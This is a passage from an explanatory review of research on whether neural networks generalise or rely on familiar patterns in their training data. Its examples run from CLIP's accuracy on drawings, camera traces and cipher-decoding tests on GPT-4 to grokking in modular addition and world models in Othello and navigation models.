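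The model trained only on natural images was the most accurate of the four on natural images, so it was not weaker in general, but it was less than half as accurate as the others on renditions. When models were trained on collections of 4 million to 57 million natural images, their accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at about 0.4 times that of a model trained on random LAION images. Adding natural images did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger collections, though they could not test this.

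The two studies are compatible because one removed only the training images closest to the test images, so the style of the test was still familiar to CLIP. The other removed all recognisable renditions, which made the style unfamiliar. Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings therefore seems to come from training on drawings. The failure also resembles the texture preference of earlier networks, since the researchers sorted the images by texture, but drawings differ from photographs in other ways too.

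But wider familiarity does not explain everything. The model trained only on natural images still recognised some renditions, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to recognise them with the same accuracy. Some of what a network learns from photographs evidently carries over to drawings. The natural-image model also matched ordinary CLIP's effective robustness on photographs that differ from ImageNet's in other ways, such as the unusual viewpoints in ObjectNet. This could be better generalisation, but it could also be familiarity, since a collection of 57 million images probably includes many objects from odd angles.

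### Traces of the camera

Broad collections can also contain shortcuts, including some that people cannot see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for other programs to use. They trained linear probes to predict from these features how each picture was taken or processed. With the best encoders trained on images and text, a probe could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

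In the camera test, the researchers hid the central 95% of each picture so that its subject would provide few clues. Probes on all the image-and-text encoders still picked the correct camera manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a modern smartphone and with an older digital camera, to test whether these traces affect an encoder's results. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. In the first condition, the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the partner, so camera traces could not favour a wrong answer. In the second, they came from the same type as the original photograph, so the traces favoured every wrong answer over the partner. Every encoder did worse in the second condition, and one with a nearly perfect score in the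 first could fall below 85%. Both photographs in a pair showed the same scene, so harder subjects cannot explain the difference between conditions.

Encoders trained on images and text were the most sensitive to these traces, followed by some classifiers trained on labels. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or captions, were the least sensitive.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attributed networks' sensitivity to image-processing and camera traces to correlations in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test the effect of such correlations, they gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting, then processed a chosen share of the training pictures with their class's setting and the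 rest with random ones. As that share rose, the trained networks became more sensitive to traces of JPEG compression, resizing and the camera. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures processed with their class's setting, as one would expect of a shortcut.

A larger collection does not necessarily weaken these correlations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and JPEG setting was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet collection and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the JPEG setting. Their training also differed in small ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with assigned settings. The result still fits the compression account, which predicts that a network with enough data will learn even cues that may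 fail elsewhere.

Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by its nearest labelled neighbours in the encoder's features. In one condition, only the labelled pictures of the right class shared the test picture's processing. In the other, only the labelled pictures of the wrong classes did. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much processing alone can affect classification. The table gives the gaps for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gap in the camera test, and the effect of two remedies.

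| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 78.2% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Extra alterations in training | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Correction after training | 77.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

These gaps are small for deliberately extreme conditions. The extra alterations randomly change a picture's colours, turn it grey or blur it, which removes much of the fine detail that carries the traces. DINOv2's training includes the same alterations, which probably explains part of its resistance. Another likely reason is that DINOv2 trains without labels or captions, so a link between cameras and subjects is less useful in training. The correction after training adds a single linear layer that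 makes JPEG settings harder to read from the features.

The extra alterations also raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0%, although the researchers had added no sketches to the training data. Part of this gain may again come from familiarity, because grey photographs look more like pencil sketches than colour photographs do. This explanation does not apply to the added layer, because its training varied only the JPEG settings. The layer improved OOD accuracy for many encoders, particularly the most sensitive ones, but sometimes lowered it for DINOv2.

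### Reliability through coverage

A model can become more reliable without getting any better at handling unfamiliar inputs. If a share s of the inputs it meets in use resemble its training data, its overall accuracy is

s × (accuracy on familiar inputs) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on unfamiliar inputs).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on familiar inputs and 40% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If 70% of inputs are familiar, its overall accuracy is 75%. If broader training data raises that share to 95%, overall accuracy rises to 87.5%, even though its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is still 40%.

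For many uses, that is an improvement, and collecting drawings may be the easiest way to make a classifier work on drawings. But the higher average is weak evidence of how the model will do on kinds of input that nobody thought to collect. Ordinary testing also turns up fewer failures on such inputs, so engineers may have less warning. To find out whether a model handles unfamiliar inputs better, they have to keep at least one whole kind of input out of the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions.

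## How language models depend on what is common in their training text

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This text covers so many subjects that few questions are completely unfamiliar to the model. But some words, phrasings and tasks appear far more often than others, and a model can be more accurate on the common ones even when the rare ones are no harder.

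### Shared words and sentence patterns

Early text classifiers relied on shortcuts as simple as an image classifier's use of the background to identify a bird. In 2019, R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test for networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, the usual training dataset for this task, a second sentence that repeats words from the first usually follows from it. HANS includes pairs for which this cue gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second.

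In every HANS pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half the pairs. A rule based only on shared words would score 100% on that half and 0% on the other. BERT, a leading network of the time, scored above 80% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first and usually wrong when it didn't.

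Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested which surface patterns were used by BERT and by RoBERTa, a later version trained on more text. A language model proposed patterns, and statistical tests identified those associated with a particular label in MNLI. When the word "never" appears, the odds that two sentences are labelled a contradiction are 2.86 times as high. The researchers then used another model to remove each pattern from real examples while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's answer changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the patterns for contradiction, although both networks had trained on the same labelled pairs. Retraining on groups balanced for the patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

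Larger models take subtler shortcuts of the same kind. Chantal Shaib and colleagues (2025) studied sentence templates, which are sequences of grammatical categories such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. Some templates occur mainly with one topic, so a model can learn to treat the template as a sign of the topic. In one example, they replaced most of the words in "Where is Paris located?" with others of the same category to make "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and the model still answered "France". This is weak evidence on its own, because "France" is also a sensible guess at what a confused user wanted. Their training experiment gives stronger evidence. They trained OLMo-2 models on artificial data that tied templates to topics, and the models became much less accurate when a question about one topic came in another topic's template. The researchers also found signs of the same dependence in GPT-4o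 and Llama 4 Maverick.

### Why a common answer comes out right more often

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) made a more general prediction in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, based on how language models are trained. They expected accuracy to rise with the frequency of the task, the answer and, to a lesser extent, the input, even in tasks where frequency does not affect which answer is correct.

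Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a proposed answer. The second is how probable that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a coded message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are seldom exactly zero, so the second factor can influence the result.

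In one test of decoding a cipher, the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose a model gives the correct sentence a fit of 0.9 and the version with "changed" a fit of 0.01, but the wrong version is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text. Multiplying fit by relative probability gives the wrong version a weight of 10 and the correct one a weight of 0.9, so the model produces the wrong version about 92% of the time. If the model were better at decoding the cipher and gave the wrong version a fit of 0.0001, the error rate would drop to 10%. Greater skill at the task therefore reduces the influence of frequency but doesn't necessarily remove it.

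The first factor is less precise for a rare task because the model has seen few examples of it. In the extreme case, every answer seems to fit about equally well, and the model gives one that is probable as text. GPT-4 decoded one message that had been encoded with a shift of 10 as "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of the same speech. The correct answer was a sentence about a university professor.

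How common an input is should matter less, because networks often handle new inputs of a familiar kind. It matters most when the answer has to come from memory. When McCoy and colleagues asked models for the birthdays of public figures, the models did much better on common names. On most of the other tasks, the frequency of the input had little or no effect.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on some of their comparisons.

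| What differs | Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encode a message with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin (usual or unusual variant) | 42% | 23% |

The experiment with all 25 possible shifts gives the best evidence that models don't fail on rare versions just because those versions are harder. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. Shift 1 is the simplest illustration of the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of the messages with each of these three shifts and less than 3% with each of the others. Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern,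 because a shift of 2 can't be much harder than both 1 and 3. Claude 3 also did best at 13, but it handled some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned something closer to a general method.

When language models counted the words in a list, many were also unusually accurate when the answer was a multiple of 10, which people write more often than the numbers on either side. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common a number is in text (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70).

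A better objection to comparing common and rare answers is that the rare ones may be harder to decode. A person decoding "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" can use the first few words to guess or check the rest, but gets no such help with "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Some of GPT-4's drop in accuracy may have the same cause. Still, a person working letter by letter has no reason to change a correctly decoded "chanted" to "changed", yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made this kind of substitution more often than they gave the correct sentence.

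McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot do the harder ones. They mostly used simple prompts and note that better prompting can raise accuracy considerably.

### Setting the frequency in training

Common tasks in web text differ from rare ones in more than frequency. For example, people may write more explanations of a common cipher as well as more examples of it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this problem by adding artificial tasks to a language model's training text at chosen frequencies. One task was to compare numbers and another was modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. Both tasks would otherwise have rarely appeared in that form, so the researchers knew how many examples each model had seen.

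Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare in the training data. Features useful for the tasks were also easier to find inside models that were larger or had been trained on more examples of them. How often a task must appear for a model to learn it therefore depends on the model's size. A larger successor to a 2023 model, trained on the same text, may learn a task that was too rare for the earlier model.

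Rare words can also make a familiar rule harder to apply. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the sentences contain common, rare or very rare words. One set concerns which noun a word such as "himself" can refer to. In yes-or-no questions, the average accuracy of six models on this set was 90.5% with common words and 72.6% with very rare ones. On another set, about choosing between "that" and words such as "what", accuracy was 80.6% with common words and 80.4% with very rare ones. General confusion from rare words should have lowered both scores noticeably, so their effect seems to depend on the rule being tested.

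*FreqBLiMP* does not treat the larger drops as proof that the models lack the grammatical rule, because some rare words also fit less naturally into a given construction and some of the altered sentences are ambiguous.

### The cipher test on later models

Reasoning models are trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the earlier study with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers but only 47% of those with the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 overall, but its gap between common and rare answers was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

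The frequency of the task mattered much less than before. o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and in reverse order. But most of its scores were so high that there was little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i" and the model therefore had to compare later letters, it sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters more accurately than text shifted by 12 when the answers were less probable.

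The rare version of a task could take more work even when accuracy was nearly the same. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it wrote far longer chains of thought for the second letters. A test that records only the answers would not show this difference.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper about writing better instructions for models, reports newer results on decoding seven-letter strings, with 25 examples for each of the 25 shifts. With a simple prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B got 44.2% of the 625 examples right, GPT-4o got 79.5%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got 98.4% at its highest effort setting. Since 22 of the 25 shifts are uncommon, o3-mini must have handled uncommon shifts well. But all the answers were strings that are common in text,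 so the test doesn't show whether o3-mini had also overcome the preference for common answers.

Chen and colleagues also show that scores can depend heavily on the instructions. When a model first wrote a general strategy for the task and then followed it, Llama 3.1 405B improved from 44.2% to 61.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 30.4% to 57.6%. In the largest models examined shift by shift, the uncommon shifts gained most. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new instructions prompted the models to wrap round from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. The models' parameters had not changed, so they had failed on uncommon shifts partly because they did not use a method they could carry out. Another style of prompt reduced o3-mini's score at the highest effort from 98.4% to 24.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

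GPT-4o did much worse in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), where it got at most 36% of answers entirely right on ordinary text with a shift of 12. Its score was lower than on seven-letter strings partly because the texts were longer. A model that converted each letter correctly with a probability of 96.8%, independently of the others, would get 80% of seven-letter strings entirely right but only 38% of 30-letter messages. However, about 21% of GPT-4o's characters were wrong on average, far more than the 3.2% such a model would get wrong, so many of its answers must have been badly wrong.

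*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* also gives an example of how writing out the steps can help. With a shift of 6, GPT-4o correctly decoded "good deeds bring joy" after listing every letter. When it encoded the same sentence without writing out any steps, it gave "muut jkkjy hxotm puze", which has two of the four words right. The correct answer is "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue".

Sweigart (April 2026) reported in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that even the fast versions of current models could read a coded message, a clear improvement on GPT-4. But the test used one message in plain English with a shift of 13, so both the task and the answer were of a kind common in training text.

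### New rules and new wording

A more general way to make a task unfamiliar is to change one of its usual conventions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks and tested GPT-4 and other models of that year. One task was addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so that 35 + 28 is 64. Other tasks used chess with the starting positions of two kinds of piece swapped, and a programming language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 added almost perfectly in base 10 but was much less accurate in base 9. On most tasks the models still did better than guessing under the new rules, so they had some ability that didn't depend on the usual convention.

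Wu and colleagues asked separate questions to check that the models had understood the new rules. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation, but base 9 could still be harder for a model that understands it. People would also be slower in base 9, and would make more mistakes if they had to answer at once. Comparing unusual bases with each other is more informative. Models generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six extra digits and is hardly simpler than base 11, so practice explains that difference better than difficulty does.

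People may disagree about which convention is right. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares textbook logic with the conclusions people ordinarily draw. If a parent says "If you tidy your room, you can watch a film", most children conclude that an untidy room means no film, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. Reasoning models were nearly perfect where the two kinds of reasoning agree, but matched everyday reasoning much less well where they differ, probably because their training rewards formal answers in mathematics and logic. This is a failure only if the user wanted everyday reasoning.

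Other tests keep the rules and change only the details. GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, which had been public for years. Their scores also varied across the 50 new sets of problems.

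Much of that variation could be chance. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem independently, its score on a set of 100 will have a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 3.6 points.

About 95% of such sets would give scores between 78% and 92%, even if names and numbers made no difference to the model. A drop of two or three points from the original 100 problems is therefore weak evidence that the new names and numbers affected a single model. A drop that recurs across many models is stronger evidence, but weaker than if each model had answered different problems. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

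Adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer to a maths problem lowered accuracy by up to about 65 percentage points for the weakest models and by about 17 points for o1-preview, drops too large to be due to chance. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and six of Tuesday's rolls are slightly smaller than usual. The total is still 70, but a model that subtracts every number that looks like an exception will answer 64. School pupils can make the same mistake, because textbook problems seldom include a number that isn't needed. The mistake still fits the account of shortcuts well, since using every number is usually a good rule for such problems.

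Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested rewording on a wider range of subjects. They had GPT-4o reword 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy for six models from 2024 and 2025 fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is thin evidence. With 100 questions, the difference between two independent scores near 60% has a standard error of about seven points, although using the same questions in both forms should make it smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing, which suggests an error in how its answers were read. GPT-4o was the only model whose accuracy did not fall, perhaps because some of the rewordings were clear only to the model that wrote them.

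*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has a better design and tests a much newer model. It gives GPT-5.4 pairs of logically equivalent problems, which in one condition use the words "front" and "behind", and measures how often the model treats the two versions alike. Without a chain of thought, the model was often inconsistent. Low reasoning effort raised its consistency by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 18.8) and its accuracy on the original versions by 20.6 points. At the largest problem size, 1,024, consistency at low effort was 78.0%, while at medium and high effort the model was nearly perfect up to that size. Some failures remained in a separate condition that required longer chains of inference.

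These results suggest that GPT-5.4 can usually handle a change of wording when it can use a chain of thought. Failure without one is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the competence. But the longer chains show that the added reasoning has limits too.

Familiar wording can also mislead a model when it belongs to a different problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares standard probability exercises with counterintuitive ones, many of which need only elementary methods. Models did much better on the standard exercises, and the paper suggests that the wording of the others triggers rules of thumb that give the wrong answer. Chains of thought generally helped. People also find the counterintuitive problems hard, so a lower score on them doesn't distinguish a model from a person. Models were also less accurate when the prompt suggested a wrong answer,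 and wrong arguments written by other models may be especially likely to mislead them.

### Reasoning steps outside the training range

Chains of thought often help, but the steps themselves may depend on familiar patterns. This is hard to test with a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what was in its training data. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) instead trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation shifted each letter along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns BIRD into CJSE. Another rotated the letters' positions, which turns BIRD into DBIR. The models learned to write out the intermediate strings when they applied one operation after another.

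The models that Zhao and colleagues tested were perfect on combinations of operations from their training data but almost never right on unfamiliar ones. They also failed when the strings were longer or shorter than those in training. Sometimes the written steps looked reasonable but did not lead to the final answer. A small amount of further training on a new combination restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data, and that extra examples widen the range of familiar cases without giving the model a general method.

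The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that such a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. He thinks a model that size can learn to apply transformations in sequence but may be too small to break them down into parts, and that reasoning appears only in larger models. The results for rare tasks in *Why Larger Models Learn More* support his concern, since model size determined which tasks a model learned at all. But his objection only weakens the small model as evidence either way, and doesn't show that large models have a general method.

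The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* places the experiment in a growing body of sceptical research, and reports the reply that models can sometimes solve problems by writing code or using other tools. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), also found that failures persist even in seemingly simple cases. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a model that solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026. An open problem has no published solution for a model to repeat, but solving one doesn't rule out a dependence on frequency, because the individual steps of a new proof may all be familiar. McCoy and colleagues predict that rare problems are harder for a model than common ones, and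 this can be true even of a very capable model.

### Predicting people without the instructions

A related dispute concerns Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on data from psychology experiments. They reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that it predicted people's choices in 160 tasks better than several models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They also reported that its predictions held for new participants and for tasks it had not been trained on. Researchers at Zhejiang University replied in *National Science Open* that it may have learned patterns in the answers instead of understanding the tasks.

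According to The Brighter Side's *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, researchers altered Centaur's input in three ways. In the first, they removed the instructions but kept the description of what participants did. In the second, they removed both and left only the markers for the choices, such as the letter J. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed this order would predict human choices badly.

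Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. But without the instructions, and even with false ones, it predicted people's choices better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks tested. With only the choice markers, it did so on two. The critics argue that a model that understood the tasks would have dropped to chance.

This conclusion is too strong, because earlier choices help to predict later ones whether or not the predictor understands the task. Centaur's scores use the negative log-likelihood, which is the same as cross-entropy with the person's choice as the right answer. Guessing between two options costs ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per choice. If people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a predictor that knows only this has an average cost of

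−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50.

A psychologist who understood the experiment perfectly could use the same habit after losing the instructions, and would also do better than chance.

However, the same calculation weakens the original claim. If habits of repeating or alternating are enough to beat the specialised models on some tasks, beating those models is not good evidence that Centaur simulates how people think about those tasks. Centaur's response to the instruction to answer J is harder to interpret. Centaur was trained to predict people, and no participant in the original experiments had received that instruction, so ignoring it improved the predictions. The result still shows that Centaur's predictions can go against the stated task.

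A clearer test would give new participants altered instructions that change their choices, such as "lose as many points as possible". Centaur would get the same instructions and the same kind of choice history. If it relied mainly on patterns in the old data, it would still predict that people try to win.

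## Whether networks learn the rule behind the examples

To examine more directly whether a network has learned a general rule, researchers can train it on a small task whose rule they know, such as a kind of addition or a board game. They can then compare that rule with the network's answers and internal activations.

### Addition as rotation

In addition modulo 113, sums wrap round at 113, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The numbers entered the network as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 70 comes after 69.

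The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, so it had memorised the training pairs. Accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network added. The network converted each number a into an angle of 360° × k × a/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means rotating by one angle and then the other. The sum wraps around at 113 without a separate step, because a full turn leads back to the start.

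With k = 14, and leaving out full turns, 70 becomes 242.1° and 60 becomes 156.1°. Together they make 398.2°, or 38.2°, which is the angle for 17. The network works with sines and cosines instead of the angles themselves, and it combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 70 and 60, this gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, so 17 scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

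With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, the angle for 25 is only 3.2° from the angle for 17, so 25 scores 0.998 and 17 scores 1. The network therefore used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 about 1.4.

A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. Nanda and colleagues tracked these frequencies during training and found that the rotation method had developed gradually. Test accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. Grokking did not occur without such a penalty.

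Accuracy on a random split doesn't show which rule a network uses, so the weights are better evidence here. The network has no symbols for numbers above 112, so the rule covers every pair it can receive.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions, can learn the task with a method that doesn't depend on these trigonometric identities. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between two kinds of circuit, or group of connected units, one that memorises and one that generalises. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, when the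 numbers were pictures rather than symbols.

### A board inside an Othello model

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on 20 million random legal games. The training data listed the squares played in each game, such as C5, but did not include the board or the rules.

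On new games, the model's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained it without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the model was not just repeating games from memory.

To test whether the model represented the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but the best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for a model with random weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for this distinction classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.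 Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the board with that change. An average of 0.12 moves per case were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

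The impossible boards are the stronger evidence, because they could not have occurred in the training games. A model that had only memorised which moves follow which positions would have had little basis for predicting moves on them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

### A street map that does not fit together

Choosing legal moves is weak evidence that a model keeps track of its surroundings. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a grid of seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, into which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no record of the grid.

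They therefore devised a stricter test and applied it to models trained on journeys through Manhattan. Each journey consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the streets.

If a model has learned the street map, it should allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and different continuations after routes that reach different places. The table shows how often each model met these two conditions, and how often it completed a valid route when the experimenters replaced some of its turns with random legal ones. The percentages in the headings are the chance of a replacement at each turn. The replacements always left a way to reach the destination.

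| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Its low score for telling places apart is partly due to its training on shortest routes, which can teach a model to rule out legal turns that lead away from the destination. This lowers the score even if the model's map is right. Detours are a fairer test, because a driver with an accurate map could recover from all of them.

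Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then drew a second map from correct routes to which they had added random errors at the same rate as the model's. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the first map's incoherence.

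### Orbits with and without Newton's law

A model can also predict well using a different rule from the one that researchers have in mind. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law as well. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error).

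They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet, and tested whether its predictions on other examples followed Newton's law. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different law in the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the same procedure started from the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

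The model had clearly not learned to use Newton's law. But a formula search always returns some formula, so the five strange formulas may partly reflect poor predictions rather than five separate laws inside the network. Learning to predict positions also required little use of forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to three features of the training. One was that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. They used ordinary numbers instead. They also varied how many positions the network received, and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught it to cope with its own small errors.

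In the network given the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). In the network given only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the more accurate network would have favoured Kepler's method.

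It is not surprising that the network with two positions encoded the force. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now its position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has to compute something like the last term to predict the curve. In these simulations, every planet also orbited the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The result shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but it is not a full answer to the earlier test, in which masses varied and the model had to use what it had learned on a new task. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian version to cope better with unfamiliar situations but did not test this.

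### Sums from many partial rules

Ordinary language models learn arithmetic from general text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four of them, including Llama 3 8B, answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. A model with a general method should have parts that it reuses across problems for stages such as carrying digits, while one that had memorised its answers would need a separate entry for each problem.

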